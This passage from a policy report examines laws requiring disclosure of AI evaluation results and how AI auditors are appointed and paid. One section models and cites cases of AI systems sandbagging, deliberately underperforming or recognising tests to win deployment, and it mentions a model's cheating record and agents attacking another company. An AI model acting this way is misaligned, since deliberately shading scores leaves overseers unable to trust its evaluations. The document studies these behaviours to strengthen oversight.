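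A law could require every developer to report its model's time horizon. Developers couldn't leave it out, and auditors could compare companies. But the law would also have to specify the scoring rule, or any of the three figures would comply. It would have to specify the harness, token budget and checkpoint for the same reason. A law that names specific metrics also can't include ones its drafters don't know about.

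A broader law could require all results of a given kind, such as every test of autonomous software work on the release candidate. The developer would then have to hand over all three figures, all ten runs rather than only the mildest, and metrics the auditor didn't know about. It would still have some discretion, for instance over whether an engineer's quick experiment was a "test" or whether last month's checkpoint was the same model. It could also bury one alarming result among thousands of routine ones, or avoid running the test.

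Another option is to require developers to disclose whatever is material to their claims about risk. Under American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A developer that claims its model can't do a week's work unaided would have to disclose the 270-hour figure, even if it thinks the figure is an artefact of cheating. This wording doesn't go out of date, and it covers metrics the auditor doesn't know about. But the developer is the first to judge what is material, and nobody can challenge its decision to withhold a result without knowing that the result exists. A developer that makes no claims would also have nothing to disclose, so the law has to specify which claims developers must make.

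Finally, a law could require the developer to answer a regulator's questions. The regulator can follow up on vague answers and ask broad questions that cover metrics it couldn't name. But the regulator learns nothing until it asks, and it needs expert staff to ask well.

A statute can combine these wordings. A short list of required metrics makes companies' disclosures comparable, a duty to disclose anything material covers what the list omits, and the power to ask questions lets the regulator check whether companies have met both requirements.

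### California and New York

California's SB 53 (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), in force since January 2026, lets developers choose their own metrics. Its most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping human control.

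When such a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of the assessments its framework called for, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. In the Act's opening findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The duties are mandatory, but two developers can measure different things and both comply. The Act doesn't define "summary", so a sentence stating that the model stayed below the company's threshold might be enough.

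Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

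SB 53 gives neither an auditor nor the Office of Emergency Services a right to demand the underlying results. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may partly make up for this. A company that published only the 11.3-hour figure while knowing of the other two could arguably have misled its readers. But the ban doesn't cover a company that stays silent, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

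New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The developer again writes its own framework and thresholds, though it must describe them "in detail".

The more important difference is who can change the rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. The department has already set quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office can also consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to ask for particular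 metrics or test settings without new legislation, although a developer might dispute how far the power extends.

New York has also begun to build the staff it needs to review the disclosures it receives. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. The Act does not give the centre a right of access to models. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

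### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to run tests as well as disclose results. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses such a risk. Companies must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also document their evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

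The Act doesn't name the metrics. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds detail. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories choose their own tests, but they must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report has to cover:

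- the evaluation results, and how the company ran and scored each test
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how scores compare across model versions and test settings
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

The comparison across settings addresses cases like GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The random samples let the AI Office check whether a low score came from inability or refusals. Five samples are too few to estimate how often either happened, but the AI Office can ask for more.

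The Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search found nobody qualified, but it must justify the omission in the Model Report. Otherwise, the Model Report must include any available reports from the evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

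The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and made its first requests that month. It can ask for the documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are inadequate, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. It can fine developers that give incomplete or misleading answers or refuse access.

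| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the metrics | Developer, through its framework | Developer, though the state office may add reporting duties | Developer, within four set risks; the Commission can ask for more or run its own tests |
| Who receives the results | Public (summaries); Office of Emergency Services (internal use) | Public (summaries); Department of Financial Services (internal use) | AI Office (full report); public (a summary where needed to assess or reduce risk) |
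| What the developer may redact | In published documents: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal limits | Same | In the AI Office's copy: only what national security law requires. In public summaries: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
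| Who enforces it | Attorney General, since January 2026 | Attorney General, from January 2027 | Commission, since August 2026 |

A developer that redacts a document under either state law must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The maximum European fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

### The federal bill

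Congress could replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill, introduced on July 23, was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, who with Representative Lori Trahan had released the draft on which the bill was based, hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office expected the bill to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

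According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft included audits every six months, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a three-year expiry for the audit and transparency rules. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

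In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators had been negotiating a separate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block releases would make a bad test result far more damaging to a developer, which can affect whether the developer runs the test.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

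Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that requiring sellers to disclose test results can discourage testing. Suppose a seller can test its product for free and buyers can't see whether it did. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and discloses. Now suppose the law makes every seller disclose any result it has, and sellers obey. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. They no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result, so it may prefer not to test.

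*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2012) studies companies that have to pay to learn about their products' risks. Once a company has this information, consumers are better off if the company must disclose it. But companies acquire more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news, so either rule can be better overall. The two rules are equivalent if companies are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for any harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. In that case, they gain nothing by hiding a risk.

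A small example shows how this could work for a dangerous-capability test. Take these figures, in millions of dollars:

- A thorough test costs the developer 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a danger.
- Showing a pass to customers and regulators is worth 2.
- Finding a danger is worth 10, because the developer can fix the problem before it causes an accident.
- If the regulator learns of the danger, delays and penalties cost the developer 20.

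The developer can also run a weak test, with little effort spent on elicitation. It costs 0.2 and finds the danger only a quarter as often, in 5% of cases. The regulator can't tell the two tests apart and draws no conclusion when the developer discloses nothing.

| Developer's choice | Expected value if disclosure is voluntary | Expected value if it must disclose any result |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 |
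| Thorough test | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Weak test | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The thorough test is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 2.6 to the developer if it can hide a bad result. The duty to disclose subtracts 0.2 × 20 = 4 from that. If the only options were the thorough test and no test, the developer would stop testing whenever disclosing a bad result lowered its payoff by more than 13.

When the weak test is available, the developer keeps testing but switches to the weak test once its loss from bad news exceeds about 2.7. This could easily be worse for an auditor than no test. A model that passes the weak test still has a 16% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% for an untested one, yet the developer can present the pass as full evidence of safety.

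The two state laws allow this. Each requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so it can't skip a test it has promised, but it can promise fewer or weaker tests when it writes the framework. The consequences of a bad result also depend partly on how the developer writes the framework, since neither Act bars the release of a dangerous model. A bad result triggers whatever safeguards the framework prescribes, and a developer that sets its thresholds high will rarely have to apply those safeguards.

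### Three remedies

The obvious remedy is to require developers to run the test as well as disclose the result, as the AI Act does. In the example, if the thorough test were the only kind, a penalty above 1.4 for not testing would be enough. With the weak test available, the penalty would have to apply to weak testing and exceed 2.6, the difference between 1.2 and −1.4. So the rule needs a minimum standard of elicitation that an outsider can check. The standard in the Code of Practice is state-of-the-art elicitation, which changes as the field advances, but whether a company met it is open to dispute.

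A law could also protect developers that report bad results in good faith. If this cut the developer's loss from a bad result from 20 to 2, the thorough test would be worth 2.2 and the weak one 2.1, so the developer would narrowly prefer the thorough one. But part of the 20 comes from safeguards and delay, which the public wants when a model is dangerous. If that part came to 12, waiving all other penalties would leave the thorough test worth 0.2 and the weak one 1.6, so the developer would prefer the weak one. Protection therefore works best alongside a testing standard. The good-faith exemption in the two state laws doesn't provide this protection, because it covers inaccurate statements and doesn't reduce the consequences of an accurate but alarming result.

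The third approach is to send results to someone who can't punish the developer. American pilots, for example, report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which generally doesn't use the reports to penalise them. A similar channel could collect failed tests, unexpected abilities and better elicitation methods from all AI developers. It suits problems the whole industry can learn from, but not decisions about whether to release a particular model, because a regulator that isn't allowed to act on a result can't protect anyone from that model.

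For release decisions, the law would do better to attach consequences to the danger itself than to the developer's discovery of it. If a regulator treats a missing or weak test as a reason to withhold approval, or can run the test itself, the developer gains much less from not knowing about the danger. The law can still forgive a developer for finding the problem late, or for an earlier mistaken claim, while requiring the safeguards.

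### When a low score benefits the tested system

An AI system may also perform differently depending on how its test results will be used. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models a system that knows its own capability, *η*, and chooses a performance level, *a*, that can't exceed it. The system incurs a penalty of ½(*η* − *a*)² for underperforming. But a high score makes its later deployment less likely, and Tian assumes the system acts as if it values deployment.

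Let *B* be the value of deployment and *δ* the weight the system gives to the future. Let *ω* be the probability that the score reaches the deployment decision, and *ν* the fall in the chance of deployment for each unit of revealed score. Lowering the score by a small amount then gains the system *δBων* per unit and costs it *η* − *a*. The best performance is where these are equal:

*a** = *η* − *δBων*, or zero if this is negative

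Suppose capability is 0.8, *δ* is 0.9, *B* is 0.5 and *ν* is 0.4. If the score always reaches the decision-maker, the system performs at 0.62. If it reaches them half the time, the system performs at 0.71, and if it never does, the system performs at its full capability of 0.8. The test is equally precise in all three cases, so the score becomes less accurate only because someone uses it.

In this model, the shortfall is the same at every capability level, except where the score is zero. A regulator who knew all the quantities could add the shortfall back to the score, but nobody knows how strongly a given system is disposed to seek deployment, if at all. The same reasoning is more certain to apply to the developer, which certainly values deployment and can lower a score by putting less effort into elicitation.

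Some evidence suggests that AI systems can reason this way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers to stay below a 50% threshold. It then reconsidered, reasoning that the test might really be about its honesty, and submitted correct answers instead.

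Kovařík and colleagues also calculate how much evidence of safety a clean test record provides. Suppose a coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, and a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and writes insecure code only in real use, it will pass every test, so the odds stay even.

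A disclosure law can't avoid this problem by ignoring the scores, because they are collected to be used. It can require the developer to disclose evidence about whether the model recognised that it was being tested, including the model's written reasoning where that exists. It can also require the developer to keep documents about the consequences of a score out of the test environment. The Code of Practice already asks signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. None of these measures is reliable against a model that can work out the consequences of a score for itself.

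### Definitions, thresholds and lists that age

Developers can also change what the law covers by fitting their products to its definitions. Under both state laws, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless it does so mainly to have them develop or evaluate it. A company might therefore avoid the release report by running a long trial with selected customers, if it can plausibly call the trial an evaluation. Developers also set out in their own frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so frequent small updates may never trigger one.

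The definition of a critical safety incident leaves a similar gap. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls counts if it substantially raises catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The exception is sensible because without it developers would have to file an emergency report whenever a safety test successfully elicited this behaviour. But it also gives them a reason to describe an embarrassing incident as part of a test. A record of the test's purpose, made before the test began, would settle most disputes about whether the exception applies.

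Numerical thresholds are easier to verify but easier to evade. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count the computing used for later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ limit, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting one training run into two. Neither mentions the computing used to train a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by moving its model to a subsidiary. However, a well-funded laboratory with few sales falls outside the fuller duties, however capable its model is. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, but the American laws don't give regulators this power.

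Thresholds that developers write for themselves are the most flexible. A company may relax its danger threshold as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not learn of the change until after the release it allowed. Requiring publication before the new threshold takes effect would prevent this and place little burden on an honest company.

A list written by the government, by contrast, may stay the same after the tests have changed. If a 2025 statute had required developers to report METR's time horizon, by mid-2026 they would have had to report a number that METR itself didn't consider robust for a leading model. A fixed list would also direct developers' effort towards the listed skills, as *Strategic Evaluation* predicts. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the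 models and companies covered, and the updates take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

Legislators can put the lasting duty in the statute and the list of required tests in regulations. The statute might require developers to disclose results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the regulator names the current tests and gives each an expiry date. An expired test would drop off the list unless someone argued for keeping it. Developers would reasonably want notice of changes to the list, but they don't need to know the specific questions on each test.

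### Whether release should be the trigger

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the main public report before or at a model's release, and the Code of Practice requires its Model Report at about the same time. This timing fits existing practice, since companies already test models and publish documents about them at launch. A release is also easy to observe, and a regulator has the most influence while a company is waiting to launch.

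Critics of this timing worry about rushed work. Companies compete to release models quickly, so any work that could delay a launch has to be finished by the launch date, whatever its quality. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with GPT-6 Astra.

A more serious objection to tying disclosure to release is that a model can do harm before then. Thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, and it may already be writing code or running experiments inside the company. If a developer uses a model internally for five months before launch, the rule doesn't require it to report anything during that time. A developer that never released its most capable model would never have to report on it, and the rule might encourage it to keep such models private.

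Moving the trigger to the start of internal use would close that gap, but it would make the rush worse. Developers continually train and try out new versions, so it is hard to say when internal use begins. They would also strongly resist publishing information about products they haven't announced.

Regular reporting avoids both problems. A developer could report every three months on all its important models, including any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than its public ones. The longest period without a report in the example would be three months rather than five. Staff could prepare the report without a launch depending on it, and the developer could send sensitive parts to the regulator and publish them later. The quarterly internal-use summaries in the two state laws already follow this pattern, although they cover only whatever assessments the company has made.

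Defenders of the release trigger can reply that a quarterly report may arrive after the damage is done. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), nobody can recall them if a later report is alarming. Regular reporting also relies on results from earlier models as evidence about newer ones. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, but a sudden jump in capability could make the last report useless. The interval between reports therefore has to get shorter as models improve faster.

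The two triggers can require different disclosures. A quarterly report can include the detailed results, a list of the tests the developer ran and its assessment of unreleased models. At release, the developer would confirm which version it is launching, report what has changed since the last quarterly report, and rerun the tests that its safety claims depend on. A model that is much more capable than the one in the last report should get a full assessment before release, even if that delays the release.

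## Appointing and paying the auditor

A duty to disclose achieves little if the auditor would rather not find a problem. In many industries the company under review chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor needs the company's goodwill to get next year's work. An AI auditor in that position has a reason to interpret borderline scores in the developer's favor and to ask for fewer metrics. Every extra request takes staff time, annoys the client and may turn up a result that delays a launch. If the fee is fixed, the auditor also earns nothing more for making extra requests.

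### Shopping, shading and vagueness

Economists have studied this problem closely in credit rating, where agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the grade.

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every rating agency is honest. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes the most favorable one. If investors don't allow for this, published ratings are too high on average, even though each agency's ratings are unbiased. The bias is larger for complex assets, because agencies disagree more about them.

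The same would happen with AI auditors. A developer that published only the lowest of three auditors' danger scores would gain in the same way as one that reports only its mildest run. If the auditors' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score averages about 0.85 standard deviations below the true score. That is less than a point if the standard deviation is 1 point, but about 8.5 points if it is 10. Auditors who scored cheating differently, for example, could disagree widely about the same model, so a developer free to choose among them would gain a great deal.

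*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, also models agencies that can inflate their ratings. An agency earns its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating, but it loses future business if a highly rated investment fails. Similarly, an auditor might earn $1 million for a favorable report on a dangerous AI model but lose $5 million in future business if the report were exposed. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so the favorable report is profitable. With a 30% chance, the expected loss rises to $1.5 million, which makes an honest report the better financial choice. The paper's economic model predicts more ratings inflation in booms, when failures are rare and more investors accept ratings without question.

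Competition can make this worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. If each auditor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that can try three of them has a 27% chance of being cleared. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they know the rating and that every rating becomes public. Payment in advance removes the agency's reward for a favorable rating, and publication stops the issuer from discarding an unfavorable one.

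An auditor can also please clients by being vague. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no rivals that announces in advance how much it will reveal. In the earlier example of safety scores between 0 and 1, suppose customers value a model at its expected score. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its fee works like Verrecchia's cost of disclosure, so developers with scores below twice the fee don't hire it. The certifier earns the most with a fee of 0.25, which half the developers pay, for an average income of 0.125 per developer.

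Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to anyone who pays. Customers assume that a developer without one has the worst possible model, worth 0. Certified models are worth 0.5 on average, so every developer is willing to pay up to 0.5. The certifier earns four times as much and tells customers nothing. "Assessed by an independent third party" could become a certificate like this if every leading developer can use the phrase and nobody has to say which metrics the assessor saw.

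In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to fuller disclosure, whereas in the other two it can do harm. The difference is that Lizzeri's seller can't suppress a report after commissioning it. So a rule-maker who wants more competition among AI auditors should first make sure developers can't suppress reports.

### What happened with bond ratings

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, securities that bundle many debts and divide them into slices of different risk. A leading rating agency often allowed a larger top-rated (AAA) slice than its main model supported. The adjustments were larger where the model allowed only a small AAA slice, and securities with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated securities met only the agency's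 default standard for the grade below.

The agency had a formal model, but its adjustments to the model's results made the ratings more generous. An AI auditor has similar freedom when it decides which refused or exploited runs to leave out. But Griffin and Tang had no comparison group of ratings that someone other than the issuer had paid for, so their study can't show that the issuer's money caused the generosity.

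Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during that period. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was stronger.

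### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested a full reform of an audit market among 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors typically charged less than a proper audit would have cost them.

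For two years, 233 of the plants came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, set high enough to cover real measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants, soon after the audit, and repeated some of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched these back-checks.

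The numbers reported under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so the incentives explained the difference, not the firms' skill or character.

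Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, since it needs only a fund and a fee schedule. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone.

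Random assignment requires more than one auditor who can do the job. Even with two, it would stop a developer from giving the next contract to the more lenient one. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Only some of those can test a model's virology skills or inspect its training.

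Back-checks are harder for AI audits than they were in Gujarat, where an engineer could put a second probe in the same chimney. A second AI auditor needs the same checkpoint, harness, token budget and scoring rules as the first. Otherwise, a different result doesn't show whether the first auditor was honest. Repeating some runs under the recorded settings would still catch invented scores and omitted failures.

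Rewarding AI auditors for matching the back-check could do harm. Auditors and back-checkers would both gain by running the conventional test in the conventional way, but the most useful auditor may be the one who finds a capability everyone else missed.

The Gujarat regulator also had a settled list of pollutants and a legal limit for each. The experiment therefore shows that how auditors are paid and appointed affects how honestly they report known metrics. It didn't test whether an independent auditor would look for better ones, and an AI auditor with secure funding could still follow an outdated list. An honest report would also change a developer's behaviour less if nobody had the power to act on it.

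### Who audits AI developers, and with what money

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff for its evaluations, according to a disclosure that NPR quotes. In 2024, METR announced about $17 million in support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative. But it gets free use of companies' models and early access to unreleased ones, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The economic models still apply if "fee" includes access, because a developer can deny an unpaid auditor its next evaluation as easily as it can deny a paid auditor its next contract.

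METR hasn't obviously softened its findings to protect that access. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating and warned readers not to mistake its own evaluation for robust oversight. A nonprofit whose staff joined because they worry about AI may care more about its reputation for candour than the profit-seeking agencies in the models do. But a rule also has to work for later auditors, whose staff may have different motives.

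Personal ties are common too. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that auditors with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they audit. Excluding everyone with such ties might rule out most of the people able to do the work.

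Commercial ties are easier to avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done anything similar, but a consultancy that sells a developer's products risks losing that business as well as its audit fee if its report is unfavorable.

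Auditors have limited capacity as well as limited money. Two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had six days on site in all. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire will share the assessments that OpenAI announced in November. METR alone is to run two assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Apollo's work will take four months.

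Auditors are unlikely to hire many more people until someone guarantees them work. METR once said that its expansion as an evaluator would depend on whether governments required access, whether companies wanted to cooperate, and whether it could recruit without neglecting its research. In the same statement, it asked people not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, without the access needed for a proper evaluation or the right to publish its findings.

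### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have legitimate reasons to want a say in choosing their auditor. They know which outside teams have the skills to test for a particular danger, whereas a public lottery could easily assign a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. An unsuitable auditor can waste a short testing period or produce a falsely low score. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, estimates that specialists spend around 10,000 hours building a serious set of dangerous-capability tests.

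Security is another reason, because every auditor with early access could leak a release date, a demonstration of misbehaviour or a model that does not refuse requests. Developers also have to support the work. Anthropic said that its early collaboration with METR required "significant science and engineering support". An auditor who already knows the company's systems needs less help and can begin sooner, which matters when a launch is days away.

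All this justifies letting a developer object to an unsuitable auditor, but it doesn't require letting the developer choose its own. A neutral body could keep a roster of qualified teams in each field and draw one at random, and the developer could then reject that team for a stated security reason. Vetting the roster in advance would save time at each launch. The neutral body would also have to track how often each developer objected, and to whom. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's 2026 agreements often let the company approve individual members of an assessor's team. It could use that power to keep out a security risk or an unusually persistent investigator.

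Some developers want advice as much as assessment. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models during training, and ITPro reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Such help may improve safety more than a formal audit would. But an adviser that later audits the same model has to judge its own work, so it makes sense to give the two jobs to different organisations.

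### Five ways to fund the work

Who pays often determines who sets the scope, and the scope largely determines which metrics the auditor will ask for.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who sets the scope | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Developer and auditor, by contract | Next year's contract depends on the client |
| Donors pay | Developer, by granting access | Auditor proposes, developer limits through access | The developer can withdraw access, and money is scarce |
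| Levy-funded pool | The fund | The fund, through approved methods | Contributors may come to control the fund |
| Government institute | Government | The institute, within a law or agreement | Exposed to political pressure, and may need the developer's consent |
| Licensed private auditors | Usually the developer, from a list | Licensing rules set a minimum, the contract sets the rest | Developers can still shop within the list |

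The levy proposed by Koivula and Tlaie comes closest to the Gujarat design. Leading companies would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At mid-2025 spending levels, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, comparable to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. One contribution at the upper end would be about three times METR's Audacious Project award. The levy would rise with investment and wouldn't depend on auditors' findings.

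Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to change companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. The plan is weakest at the start, because they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and supply the first money, and the Forum's members are the companies under review. If those companies also controlled appointments to the board or the list of approved methods, they could collectively regain the influence each had given up. Rotation also has a drawback, since an auditor may need a year to learn how a developer's systems work and would then have to leave.

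A government institute doesn't need to please a client, and it can see classified intelligence about threats. The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, far more than any donor has given METR. But the institute tests models by agreement with developers, so they can still influence what it sees. A government competing with other countries over AI may also prefer good news about its own companies.

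Donations give the auditor the most freedom to choose its questions, at least until it needs access from developers. They may suit research into new metrics better than routine annual audits, because donors can lose interest and audits required by law need reliable funding. A levy could pay for the routine audits, while donors and governments pay for research into better tests.

### California's two laws

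California has chosen to regulate private auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its expertise, explain how it manages conflicts of interest, and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

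The organisation proposes the metrics, and the state can examine them before any developer becomes a client. This review can catch an auditor who would ask for too little. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and those engineers may know of metrics that the applicants don't. But a developer can still hire no auditor, or hire the designated organisation with the least demanding list of metrics.

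The law firm Pillsbury described a 2025 version of the bill that would have given certified developers a defence in some civil lawsuits. A later version would have created a commission to write both minimum standards and more advanced ones, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law includes neither provision. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

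AB 1405, enacted the same day, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit to register with the state from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall outside this definition, because METR measured the model's capabilities.

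Registered auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit can't negotiate for a job with the company during it. An earlier version of the rules also banned auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version omits this ban, although the hope of a future job can influence an auditor as much as a present offer.

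The most useful provision for metric disclosure requires the auditor to list in its report anything within the scope that it didn't assess, along with material gaps in the evidence and access it received. The company can still narrow the scope, but it can no longer pay the auditor to keep quiet about a missing test within that scope. The auditor gives this report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

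### Illinois's compulsory audits

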